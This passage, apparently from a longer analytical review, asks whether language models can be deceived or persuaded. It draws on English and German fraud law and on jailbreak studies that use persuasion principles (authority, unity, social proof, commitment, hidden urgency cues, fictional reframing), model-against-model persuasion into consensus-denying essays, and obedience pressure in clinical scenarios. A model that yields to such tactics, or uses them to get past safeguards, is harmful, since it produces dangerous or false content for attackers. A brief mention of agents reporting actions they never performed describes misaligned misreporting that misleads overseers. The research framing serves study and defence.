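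Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires evidence, and this matters for attacks on models. Suppose Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. Several philosophers hold that Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that claims to prove it and the book convinces Ben, but not if he produces the belief by operating on Ben's brain or giving him an electric shock. On this view, the deceiver must bring about evidence, and the belief must be based on that evidence. A false assurance in an email could count as evidence. A string of characters that means nothing to a reader but changes a model's output would be more like the electric shock, even if the model had beliefs and the string altered them.

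### From a vending machine to an agent

A customer puts a slug, a metal disc the size and weight of a coin, into a vending machine and gets a chocolate bar. The customer acts as a deceiver does, by making a false thing look genuine to get a result. But the machine is literally deceived only if it believes it received a coin. It has only a mechanism whose position depends on the disc's size and weight, and if that counted as a belief, a bathroom scale would also have beliefs about the person standing on it.

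A face scanner is a harder case. A simple one compares the camera's image with stored measurements of the owner's face and opens a lock when the two are close enough. If someone holds up a photograph of the owner, the scanner registers a match that is, in a clear sense, wrong. The scanner would literally be deceived if this match were a false belief that the owner is at the door. But a doorman with that belief would also expect the owner to answer to their name, and would reconsider on hearing that the owner was abroad. The scanner's match only opens the lock, which is a weak reason to call it a belief.

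Suppose a clerk receives a forged email saying that a manager has approved the release of the supplier list, and sends the list. Clerks have beliefs, so a clerk can literally be deceived, but this one was deceived only if they came to believe that the manager had approved. A clerk who forwards whatever anyone asks for, without wondering who approved it, makes the fraud possible but isn't deceived about the approval.

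For the same email to deceive the agent, some internal state would have to represent the permission as real, arise from what the email asserts, and affect the agent's behaviour as a belief about permission would. Experimenters could check whether the agent enters the manager's name in a log of approvals, declines to send other files that the email did not mention, and stops if the manager writes to deny the story. An agent that acts on every request, or that processes the email as if its user had written it, should behave differently in at least some of these tests. The agent's own explanation would be weak evidence, since He and colleagues found agents reporting actions they had never carried out.

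The version of DeepSeek-v4 that paid a fraudster after accomplices confirmed the story is the study's best candidate for a literally deceived agent, because the accomplices supplied evidence, as a deceiver must, and the payments came afterwards. Testing whether the confirmations caused the payments would require repeating the conversation with the accomplices denying the story. Even if the result were clear, people could still disagree about whether the state responsible for the payments counts as a belief, which is part of the wider dispute about anthropomorphism.

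### The English rule that deception needed a mind

Courts had to deal with machines like these long before language models existed. England's Theft Acts of 1968 and 1978 made it a crime to obtain property or services "by deception". The committee behind the 1968 Act chose the word to shift attention from the defendant's false statement to the victim's false belief, so the legal term, like the philosophical one, centered on a false belief.

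In 1972 a trial judge ruled that jamming a parking meter with the ring from a beer can was not deception. *Davies v Flackett* (1973) is cited for the general rule that nobody can deceive a machine, because it has no mind, but the case is weak support. A published digest of it adds that the position may be different under the Theft Acts, and in *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison and Another* (2004) the High Court held that *Davies* was not authority for the rule. The rule was still widely accepted. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, described it in *Legislating the Criminal Code Fraud and Deception* (1999) as apparently settled, though with "little direct authority". According to the Law Gazette's *Criminal* (2004), a set of law reports, the court in *Holmes* accepted it too.

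The rule that a machine cannot be deceived mattered more when the defendant obtained a service than when he took property. Using a false coin in a vending machine was theft, because the customer took property, and the law treated it no differently from breaking the machine open. But a service could not be stolen, and someone who used a false coin to run a washing machine in a launderette had not obtained the wash by deception either, because no human being was deceived.

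The Law Commission's *Criminal Law Conspiracy to Defraud* (1987) describes a 1981 prosecution over a false tax return that secured repayments of value added tax. The judge held that the offence required a human mind to be deceived. Computers had helped to process the returns, and the judge found no satisfactory evidence that a person had been deceived. Parliament later closed this gap in the law on value added tax.

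The offence could still apply if a person read the false information at any point in the process. The Law Commission pointed out in 1987 that if a computer produced false output and a person acted on it, that person was deceived. In *Holmes*, an employee of a German bank had allegedly used two colleagues' passwords to send more than $15 million to an account in Amsterdam. The employee argued that a computer cannot be deceived. But the receiving bank had credited the money subject to a reservation, and the employee had sent three messages confirming the transfer. The court held that these messages deceived human beings. Under the old law, a fraud on the firm's agent might likewise have counted as deception only if the agent passed the false assurance to a manager who then approved a payment, since nobody would have been deceived if the agent paid on its own.

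The requirement of a false belief also caused problems when the target was a person. In the *Charles* case, a gambler without authority to overdraw any further bought gaming chips with 25 cheques of £30 each, backed by a cheque card. The card obliged the bank to pay, so the club didn't ask about its customers' credit. In *Lambie*, a shopper used a credit card after exceeding its limit, and the shop's manager testified to not caring about the state of the account. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld both convictions, reasoning that the club and the shop would have refused if they had known the truth.

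The Law Commission called this "constructive deception". It objected that the courts had credited the trader with "a state of mind which he or she does not in fact have". It also reported claims that juries were reluctant to convict after a trader had testified to not caring. The forwarding clerk presents the same problem as the club manager. Both would have acted differently had they known the truth, but that doesn't show that either held a false belief at the time.

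### Offences that need no false belief

One possible remedy was a statute declaring that machines can be deceived. The Law Commission rejected this in 1999 as a fiction "at least as far removed from reality" as constructive deception. It would also have had the odd result that someone who got a free arcade game by feeding the machine false data would be guilty, while someone who used a screwdriver would not. In May 2004 Baroness Scotland, announcing a government consultation on fraud, told the House of Lords that a machine "has no mind and so cannot be 'deceived'". The government proposed a new offence of obtaining services dishonestly, to cover acts such as giving false details to get data on the internet that users must pay for.

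Parliament had already dealt with forged documents differently. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 extends "inducing somebody to accept a false instrument as genuine" to inducing a machine to respond to the document as if it were genuine. This test depends on how the machine behaves, whether or not it believes anything.

The Fraud Act 2006 went further and removed deception from the main offence. A person now commits fraud by dishonestly making a representation that they know is or might be untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Nobody has to believe the representation, and the gain or loss need not happen. Under section 2(5), a representation may count as made when someone submits it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications". The Act's explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine.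 They also state that when someone misuses a credit card, it does not matter whether the merchant is deceived, which removes the difficulty in *Lambie*.

The Law Commission had thought a provision on machines unnecessary. The government added one, arguing that it would be artificial to treat software differently from a postal system where a false statement is sent but never reaches a reader.

The new offence fits the supplier-list email well, provided the outsider was dishonest and meant to make money from the list. The email falsely states that permission exists, and the outsider submitted it to a system designed to respond to messages. The offence would be complete even if the agent refused. A bare command to ignore previous instructions fits less well because it makes no explicit claim. Representations can be implied, so a prosecutor could argue that the command implies an authority the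 sender lacks, but that reading is less natural. Many jailbreaks would fall outside the offence because it requires an intent to gain money or property or to cause someone to lose it. A user who poses as a nurse to get a forbidden answer has made a false representation, but may have no such intent.

An English judge reached a similar position in a civil case. Renault offered discounts on cars to members of a pilots' association, and a company called Fleetpro entered 217 orders under the scheme over ten months, many for cars that were resold to the public. No human handled an order once it was in Renault's computer. In *Lying to the Computer* (2007), Helen Hart, a solicitor, reports that the judge accepted in principle that a claimant can sue for fraudulent misrepresentation even if the false statement went only to the claimant's machine, provided that correct information would have led the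 machine to handle the order differently. Renault's claim still failed because Renault had made a profit on every car and so had suffered no loss.

The judge's condition concerns cause and effect, and it can be tested on a model with the same comparison as the response claim. Unlike an ordering system's fixed answer, a model's answers vary. In the invented figures given earlier, the false assurance raised the agent's compliance rate from 5 to 25 per cent. If the assurance never prevented a success, it accounted for 20 of every 25 successes, or 80 per cent. No experiment of this kind could show which 20, so a court dealing with a single email would have to work with a probability.

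Germany dealt with the question of whether a machine can be deceived by creating a second offence. Section 263 of its Criminal Code, on ordinary fraud, requires the offender to cause or maintain an error in a person. In 1986 the legislature added section 263a, on computer fraud, which has no such requirement. The basic form of each offence carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Section 263a applies when someone, seeking an unlawful financial benefit, damages another's property by influencing the result of a data-processing operation. The means include incorrect data, unauthorised use of data and other unauthorised influence on the processing. A false assurance that led an agent to pay out money could count as incorrect data, and an injected command could count as unauthorised influence, so section 263a may cover some attacks that contain no lie.

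German and British lawmakers thus covered the conduct without deciding whether machines have beliefs. If a court convicted the outsider of fraud against the firm's agent, the conviction would not show that the agent was deceived. The court's findings would be about the outsider's statements and intentions, or about the effect on a computer's output.

### Authorised access

In the United States, the main computer crime statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Many of its offences depend on whether the defendant accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access they had, so someone who guesses a password may be guilty without deceiving anybody. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, despite his improper motive, because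 he was entitled to use the database. The phrase covers only entering parts of a computer that are off-limits to the person.

This makes jailbreaks awkward to prosecute as unauthorised access. A customer who jailbreaks a public chatbot is using an interface that the company opened to them. A prosecutor would have to argue that the forbidden answer was an off-limits part of the computer, although refusal training only makes the model tend to withhold it. The supplier list is more clearly off-limits, since the outsider has no permission to open the firm's files. But the agent opens them, not the outsider, using access that the firm gave it, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as access by the outsider.

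English law also has an offence based on authorisation, in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In *Zezev and Yarimaka v Governor of HM Prison Brixton and another* (2002), the court held that a person who misuses a password to place a bogus email in a computer's files, posing as the password's holder, makes an unauthorised modification that makes the computer's data less reliable. According to a summary by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (2002), the offence covers causing a computer to record that information came from A when it came from B.

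That reasoning would fit an attack that altered a model's role tags so that a stranger's text was marked as the developer's, but it fits ordinary prompt injection less well. When the agent opens the outsider's email, the software correctly tags the text as tool output. If the model then treats the email as an instruction from its user, the mistake lies in how the model processes the text.

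## Persuasion: whether models respond to reasons and social pressure as people do

Persuasion doesn't require saying anything false. An employee arguing for a new supplier may change a manager's mind with true statements alone, and the manager can weigh the argument and reject it. When researchers report that they persuaded a model, they usually mean that it gave an answer to a reworded request that it had not given to the plain one. Whether this is persuasion in the same sense depends partly on what persuasion requires of the recipient.

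### What persuasion requires

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) draws on communication research to define persuasion as intentional human communication that aims to alter other people's beliefs, values or attitudes. The sender has a goal, a message conveys it, and the recipient "must retain free will", which rules out coercion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuaders, who give people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulators, who avoid that process by deceiving them. By this standard, the outsider was trying to manipulate the firm's agent by falsely telling it that it was already authorised to share the supplier list.

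An attacker's goal and message are easy to identify, but the recipient's freedom is not. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam apply the word "persuasion" to models immediately after defining it, without explaining what free will would mean for a program. On a minimal reading, it means that the recipient can still refuse. Models usually meet this condition, since they often refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next, but so would a worn vending machine that sometimes rejects good coins.

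Showing that a model has changed its belief is also hard. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that repeated the same false statement throughout conversations with seven models. The share of responses affirming the statement ranged from 0.08 to 12.3 per cent across the models, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. A person who did that within one conversation would seem confused or evasive rather than persuaded. A single answer that agrees with the user is therefore weak evidence that a model's belief has changed.

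*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion more broadly, so that a change in behaviour also counts. This lets an experimenter measure persuasion by the compliance rate, without evidence about beliefs. It also makes a claim of persuasion weaker, because a model could comply more often without weighing any reason. Most experiments on persuading models use this broader sense, so they can mainly support the response claim, that models react to wording as people do.

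### Forty techniques

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to apply research on human persuasion to jailbreaks. They argued that earlier attackers had treated models either as algorithms to break with meaningless strings or as instruction followers to trick with invented scenarios. They proposed treating models instead as "human-like communicators" that ordinary users might persuade.

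Zeng and colleagues collected 40 techniques in 13 groups from psychology, sociology, marketing and communication research, including appeals to logic, endorsements by experts, compliments, favours and time pressure. The list goes beyond persuasion as communication researchers define it, because it includes threats, false promises and false information. They classed these as unethical but tested them alongside the rest.

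Researchers trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite forbidden requests using whichever persuasion technique they named, then sent 33,600 rewritten requests to the ordinary GPT-3.5. The ordinary model blocked the requests when they were worded plainly. Appeals to logic and claims of official endorsement were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time for some kinds of harmful request. Threats were generally less effective.

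A second experiment used 50 requests and imitated a persistent user. For each request, the attack tried each of the 40 techniques in a new conversation and went through the list up to ten times, making up to 400 attempts. It succeeded for at least 92 per cent of the requests on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This result shows what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it is weak evidence of how persuasive any one message was.

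In a shorter comparison, with three passes through the list, the attack succeeded for 88 per cent of the requests on GPT-4 and for none on two Claude models. The Claude models had also learned from human writing, so that alone did not make a model easy to persuade. Zeng and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's training method, which relies partly on feedback from AI, may explain the difference.

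The experiments also did not establish whether persuasion made the rewritten requests work. The rewritten requests were longer than the plain ones and often gave a purpose. In one published example, the user poses as an expert who needs the material for public safety. Zeng and colleagues did not test rewrites of similar length that gave the same purpose without a persuasive technique.

Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam's paper has the same gap, and it also gives the rewritten requests more chances to succeed than the plain ones. An uncensored model rewrote each of 520 harmful requests in seven ways, and the attack counted as successful if any of the seven worked, while the plain request got one attempt. For Llama 3, the success rate rose from 20 to 46 per cent. But seven independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance, would succeed at least once 79 per cent of the time, so the extra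 attempts alone could account for the rise. For Phi-4, the rate rose from 0.8 to 29 per cent. Seven attempts at the plain rate would succeed at most about 5 per cent of the time, so the rewriting itself had some effect on Phi-4, though not necessarily through persuasion.

The models that Zeng and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but some of their findings have held up. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasive jailbreaks on open models in English and several Indian languages. Claims of authority, misrepresentation and appeals to logic again worked much better than some other techniques. The attacks succeeded more often in languages the models handled well, such as English and Hindi, and low success rates in some other languages often reflected poor command of the language rather than better safety training. This suggests that a persuasive message works only if the model can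 process its meaning. Later researchers have also improved the experiments by comparing each persuasive prompt with a similar one that lacks the persuasive element.

### Cialdini's seven principles and the pilot study

The best-known studies of this kind come from a group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that includes the psychologist Robert Cialdini. His book *Influence* sets out seven principles that make people more likely to say yes. People defer to experts and officials (authority), act consistently with what they have already done (commitment), help those they like (liking), return favours (reciprocity), value what may run out (scarcity), copy people like themselves (social proof) and favour members of their own group (unity).

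In the 2025 pilot, Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each persuasion principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone. Across 28,000 conversations, the principles raised the average compliance rate from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent.

The control prompts show that the model also reacted strongly to other differences in wording. For the drug request, compliance across the seven controls ranged from 0.7 to 99.9 per cent. The highest rate came from the control for liking, which praised human beings in general before asking a favour, so praising the model itself could hardly raise compliance further. In the test of social proof, GPT-4o mini gave an insult 96 per cent of the time when the user said that 92 per cent of other models had agreed to give one, and still did so 90 per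 cent of the time in the control, where the figure was only 8 per cent. Something else in the prompt, perhaps its mention of a study, seems to have mattered far more than what the other models had done.

The researchers also ran the pilot on GPT-4o, a larger model, using 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12, GPT-4o always complied without persuasion, and in 10 it never complied, with or without it. In the other 27, the principles raised compliance from 23 to 33 per cent. Averaged over all 49 combinations, the increase would be less than 6 percentage points.

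### The 2026 study

In May 2026 the group published a larger study in the journal PNAS, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). It tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The user always asked how to make a regulated substance.

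To choose the substances, the researchers grouped entries from official American lists by type and ran a preliminary test of every candidate. They then drew six, each from a different group, that the models had sometimes refused to help with and sometimes helped with. This avoided the problem that had made many of the GPT-4o results uninformative, but it also means that the study's average may not hold for requests that the models almost always refuse.

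Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt made 252 combinations. The researchers ran each one 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another language model scored every answer as no compliance (a refusal), partial compliance (an outline that held back key details) or full compliance (a detailed account). Two people also rated a sample, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the model's (a correlation of about 0.73). The scale measured how much detail an answer gave, not whether the chemistry was correct.

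*Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that compliance rose from 35.3 per cent with control prompts to 51.3 per cent with persuasive ones. These figures count compliance "in some capacity", so they appear to include partial answers. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment, in which the model first answered a milder request, had the largest effect. Excluding it lowers the average increase from 16 to about 12 percentage points.

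The other six principles gave the following results, each averaged over 18,000 conversations.

| Principle | What changed between the two prompts | Control (%) | Persuasive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | In an imagined scene, a famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 25 | 35 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's past explanations instead of just mentioning them | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | The user has put more work into some notes provided for the model | 24 | 31 |
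| Scarcity | The data sent with the request suggest that the system will soon restart | 54 | 63 |
| Social proof | An added clause describes students' interest in such methods as common | 57 | 76 |
| Unity | In an imagined scene, a sister asks instead of a stranger | 23 | 45 |

Appeals to unity raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points across all the models and substances, but in one case the increase was much larger. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that replacing the stranger with a sister in a request about one steroid raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6 to 66 per cent.

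The control prompts were not supposed to use any principle, yet their compliance rates ranged from 19 to 57 per cent. That 38-point gap is larger than the increase from any of the six principles in the table. As in the pilot, ordinary choices of wording and format affected the answer at least as much as the social cue did.

The study used one pair of prompts for each principle. With 18,000 conversations, it measured each pair's effect precisely, but it could not show how similar the effect of a different appeal to authority, for example, would be. Meincke and colleagues accept this and warn against using the results to rank the principles. Other experiments give different rankings. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), unity accounted for the smallest share of successful prompt injections (10.4 per cent) and social proof for the largest (18.1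 per cent). Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam found that authority was the most effective principle on two open models and the least effective on a third. They describe such differences as each model's "persuasive fingerprint", but because the prompts were rewritten automatically, the differences might also come from how well each rewrite happened to suit a model.

### What the prompts changed

A matched pair of prompts isolates a social cue only if nothing else differs between them. In the authority and unity conditions, the prompt told the model to play a chemistry student and described someone approaching with the question. That person was a character in the scene, and the chatbot's user stayed the same. The model may have been predicting what the student would do, since in most stories a student answers a sister more readily than a stranger. If so, the sister's request made a helpful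 reply fit the story better without putting any pressure on the model.

The control may also have affected the result, because a stranger who walks up to a student and asks how to make a controlled substance is more suspicious than a sister who asks. Part of the increase could therefore come from removing a reason for suspicion rather than adding a feeling of kinship. An experimenter could separate these effects by adding a neutral character, such as a classmate, or by having the user claim the relationship directly, without a scene.

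The pilot offers some evidence that the effect does not depend entirely on fiction. In its unity prompt, which had no fictional scene, the user told the model that it understood them and felt like family. Compliance with the drug request rose from 30 to 54 per cent. But the pilot used an older model, and the added sentences also changed the tone of the request.

The social proof condition raises a different problem because its prompts include information about how ordinary the question is. Both versions described the synthesis as a common topic in university courses, and the persuasive version added that students often look for different methods. A reference librarian might reasonably be more helpful after learning that a question came from a standard course, without giving in to social pressure. The control already made the request look ordinary, which may explain why it had the highest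 compliance rate of the seven controls.

If the models used such information to judge whether a request was legitimate, they were responding to something closer to a reason than to social pressure. The reason might be false, as might the information the librarian received. An experimenter could test this by mentioning an equally common behaviour that is irrelevant to legitimacy, such as most students asking their questions in the evening.

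Scarcity fits the human principle least well. People want something more when it may run out, but the experiment didn't offer the model anything scarce. The time limit applied to the system's ability to answer, and only the user stood to lose by it. A person might still hurry to help before closing time, but because of urgency rather than because the thing on offer had become more attractive.

### The explanation from training text

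Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why the prompts work, but they suggest two causes. Human writing contains many passages in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers, so a model trained to predict text learns that compliance tends to follow such cues. Developers then train the model further on human judgments of which answers are helpful and polite, which may reward the same habits.

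In the pilot, the researchers applied this explanation to each principle separately. They suggested, for example, that titles and credentials often come before words of acceptance, which would make a compliant answer more likely after a mention of an expert. This statistical explanation is plausible, and it differs from the usual explanations of human behaviour, such as respect for an expert or a feeling of obligation. If it is correct, it supports the response claim and counts against the mechanism claim.

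However, the explanation fits almost any result in which a social cue raises compliance. It also covers the possibility that the model was continuing a story, since stories are training text too. A better test would use a cue that should affect people and models differently, and Meincke and Shapiro described one in an interview with Dolan. A model was more likely to take an action when told that a survey of people favoured it, but a survey of AIs had no effect. Under the principle of social proof, a target follows others like itself, so a model that classed itself with other AIs should have followed the AIs. The result fits better with learning from human writing, which would contain many examples of people following other people but very few of AIs following AIs.

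That result supports the explanation from training text, although the interview gives no figures. It does not fit perfectly with the pilot, in which the social proof prompt described how other models behaved. Compliance with the drug request rose from 1 to 17.5 per cent when the prompt claimed that a larger share of models had complied. The models and wording differed between the two cases, and nobody has yet reported a direct comparison.

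The group also concludes that the weakness is "sociological, not technical". This largely describes the skills an attacker needs, since anyone can give a compliment or claim to know an expert. It is less convincing for the scarcity condition, where the request was written as a message between computer programs. It also conflicts with the group's own explanation of the cause, which depends on what text companies train their models on and which answers they reward. Both are technical choices that a company could change.

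### How human the response is

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour but comes from a system without human experience. In the pilot, they wrote that AI systems "lack human consciousness and subjective experience" but "demonstrably mirror human responses". They therefore claim that models respond as people do, but leave open how the response comes about. This is more careful than saying that models feel flattered, and it still gives the researchers a reason to use psychology to decide what to test.

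But the studies compared the models with earlier research on human persuasion, not with people given the same requests. In a 1966 study, for example, nurses followed improper medical orders more often when a caller claimed to be a doctor. The effects go in the same direction in models and people, but their sizes differ, at least in the pilot, where the researchers noted effects about ten times as large as is typical in social science. A fairer test would give the paired prompts to people who also have reasons to refuse, such as pharmacists or chemistry tutors, to see whether the same differences between the prompts affect them, and by as much.

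Persuasion had a smaller effect in the 2026 study than in the pilot, 16 points instead of about 39. Meincke and colleagues suggest this is because the pilot used a smaller model without reasoning and included an easier request, the insult. The insult cannot explain much of the difference, because the pilot's drug request alone showed an increase of 38 points. Reasoning may have helped, but the main study had it switched on throughout and did not compare the same models with less reasoning or none. Without that comparison, the study also cannot confirm the group's suggestion that the weakness lies "below the surface of explicit reasoning". GPT-4o, which did not use reasoning, had been harder to persuade than GPT-4o mini.

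### When a model names the tactic

The reasoning models sometimes identified the tactic. In the liking condition, one wrote in its intermediate steps, "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when a model detects persuasion, it does the opposite of what the user wants and compliance rates "plummet". They compared this to how people become harder to persuade once they notice a sales technique. This idea is part of the Persuasion Knowledge Model in social psychology, which *PsychJail* (2026) summarises as describing how people interpret a message differently once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them.

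A model that simply became more compliant after every friendly phrase would not show this similarity to people. It also resembles a result from He and colleagues' simulated frauds, in which attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded less often once the fraudster added crude commands. But the intermediate text does not reliably show what caused the answer, and the researchers have not published compliance rates for conversations with and without such a remark. Refusal training could also have taught models to reject certain familiar phrases rather than to recognize persuasion more generally. An experimenter could test this by measuring whether detecting one tactic makes a model warier of a different one later in the conversation.

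Because newer models could detect the cues, the researchers had to make them more subtle. Meincke and Shapiro described placing the countdown to a restart within a long list of dull information. The researchers therefore developed at least some of the prompts by finding out what the models would not notice. This is a reasonable way to show that persuasion can still work, but the 16-point increase is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user's first attempt at flattery or urgency would achieve. Hiding the cue also weakens the comparison with people, because they would have to notice a deadline before they hurried to meet it.

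Some of the defences that Zeng and colleagues tested do not depend on recognition. When software rephrased the user's message before GPT-4 received it, the success rate of their attack fell from 92 to 60 per cent. It would be hard to protect a clerk this way, because someone would have to rewrite every conversation. Rephrasing probably also changes honest requests, a drawback that Zeng and colleagues acknowledged.

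### Orders, threats and payment

If models respond to social pressure as people do, direct orders and threats should also make them more compliant. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pressures based on Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which volunteers obeyed orders to give other people what they believed were electric shocks. Twenty models played hospital staff and chose among four actions, two of them unsafe. The cases included invented situations and 100 real hospital discharge recommendations, each followed by a request that contradicted it.

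The prompt added either no pressure or one of six kinds: a superior gave an order, someone else accepted responsibility, time was short, refusal would count against the worker, colleagues had already complied, or the task was an impersonal part of the system. Omar and colleagues wrote three versions of each kind, so their results depend less on a single wording than those of the Wharton studies. They collected about 10 million answers.

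Without pressure, the models chose an unsafe action 14.3 per cent of the time. Orders from a superior had the largest effect, raising this to 16.0 per cent. Threats and reports that colleagues had complied had smaller effects of similar size. The ranking was the same in the invented and the real cases, so the models responded to pressure consistently. But an increase of less than two percentage points is far from the obedience Milgram's experiments are known for, and Omar and colleagues did not test human clinicians on the same cases.

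A one-sentence reminder to check or escalate any unsafe choice lowered the overall rate of unsafe choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent, and the rate in the real cases from 46.6 to 24.5 per cent. The totals may be unreliable, because the paper's overall rate without the reminder is higher than its rate for any single condition, and an average can't be higher than every value in it. Even so, the reminder's effect was several times that of any pressure. This modestly supports the defence claim, since a similar reminder might help hospital staff, but the order of the pressures stayed the same and many unsafe choices remained.

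Models may also respond to their own assigned rank. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that in simulated conversations, models assigned lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. Research on human hierarchies would predict this. But as with the sister in the Wharton study, a model told it is a subordinate may be playing the part of one.

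Threats and offers of payment are useful tests because a model has no obvious use for money and nothing obvious to fear. Chatbot users have tried both, but there is little evidence on payment. Offering an incentive was the least successful of Cohen and Heverin's four tactics, but their prompt had no matched control, so the result cannot show whether the offer helped. If offers did raise compliance, training text could explain it, because in human writing people often agree after someone offers to pay.

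### One model arguing with another

Everyday persuasion usually takes several turns, with the persuader adapting to each objection. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model act as a user and try over five turns to get another to write a persuasive essay against the scientific or historical consensus. The six topics included creationism, a flat earth, the dangers of vaccines and Holocaust denial. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each took both roles in every pairing, including with copies of themselves, across 540 conversations.

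Opus got another copy of Opus to write the essay in 65 per cent of their conversations. The rate depended heavily on the topic. Opus wrote the creationist essay in every conversation, whichever model asked, while the three models together wrote only one Holocaust denial essay in 90 conversations. Some of the rates were low partly because the attacking model refused to ask. Qwen never made the opening request for Holocaust denial and made the one about race and intelligence less than half the time. But Grok always asked for the Holocaust denial essay and never obtained one. Persuasion seems to have worked best where a model was already less inclined to refuse.

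As the attacker, Opus generated two arguments that were not in its instructions, that other AI systems handled such requests and that refusing to set out a position keeps readers from evaluating it. The instructions were to use a new argument each turn and, if the other model kept refusing, to request the essay as the words of a fictional character. The results therefore combine the effects of argument, repetition and a change of task. As the target, Opus also wrote the essay in 17 per cent of conversations after the opening request, before there was any refusal to overcome. The study had no condition in which the attacker just repeated the request five times, which would have shown how much the arguments contributed.

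The attacker's skill made some difference, but the target mattered more. Against Qwen3.5-397B, Opus succeeded 40 per cent of the time on average across the topics, while an older, smaller model succeeded 10 per cent of the time. Yet three Qwen3.5 models of very different sizes all succeeded 27 or 28 per cent of the time. When the older, smaller model was the target, it wrote the essay at least 78 per cent of the time on average, whichever model attacked it. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that a target's generation of refusal training has the largest effect. In a separate experiment, *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* found that a model without reasoning did poorly as the attacker, even with the instructions that reasoning models had used.

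Their experiment counted essays, so it could not show whether any model had come to accept what it wrote. In several conversations about climate change, Opus wrote the essay but added a note describing it as one-sided advocacy, and kept the note when the attacker asked three or four times to have it removed. The scoring counted these essays as successes for the attacker. Persuasion as communication research defines it requires a change of belief or attitude, so the note is evidence that the attacker had failed to persuade Opus.

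## Priming and commitment: how earlier text changes later answers

Of the seven principles in the Wharton study, only the prompt for commitment included an earlier question and answer. The forbidden request stayed the same. Some researchers say that the earlier text in this kind of attack primes the model, and others say that the model commits itself by answering the first question. Psychologists have studied both effects in people, but they use "priming" for more than one kind of effect, and the evidence for one kind is now very weak.

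### Priming in people

In the psychology of language, priming is a modest effect on how people process words. Someone who has just read "nurse" will generally recognise "doctor" faster than someone who has just read "cat". The usual explanation is that related concepts are strongly connected in memory, so activating one makes the others easier to recall. Many experiments have found a similar effect for sentence forms, called structural priming. After hearing or saying that a woman "gave the man the book", rather than "gave the book to the man", people are more likely to use the same form in their next sentence, even if that sentence is about something else.

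Social priming is the bolder idea that subtle cues can also change what people do. In a famous 1996 experiment, people who had seen words associated with old age walked more slowly as they left the laboratory. In another, people primed with the word "professor" scored 13 per cent better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans".

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce these findings. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (*Behavioral Priming*, 2012) repeated the walking experiment with automatic timing and more participants, and found no effect. They then ran it again, leading half of the experimenters to expect slower walking and the other half to expect faster walking. Participants walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to.

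*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat social priming experiments as exactly as possible. Of the 18 attempts that involved an original author, 12 succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was virtually zero. Some defenders of priming reply that the effects depend on details of the setting that nobody has fully identified. Dai and colleagues pooled the existing research in a 2023 meta-analysis and concluded that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon". Mac Giolla and colleagues object that pooling studies inflates the result if successful studies were more likely to be published, and that statistical corrections for this are imperfect.

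An attack paper that cites psychology to support "priming" may be relying on either a well-supported effect on language or a doubtful effect on behaviour.

### Structural priming in language models

Language models show structural priming, the well-established tendency to reuse the grammatical form of an earlier sentence. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) used priming to investigate what models represent about grammar. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, tended to complete a sentence in the same form as the previous one. As in people, the effect was stronger when both sentences used the same verb.

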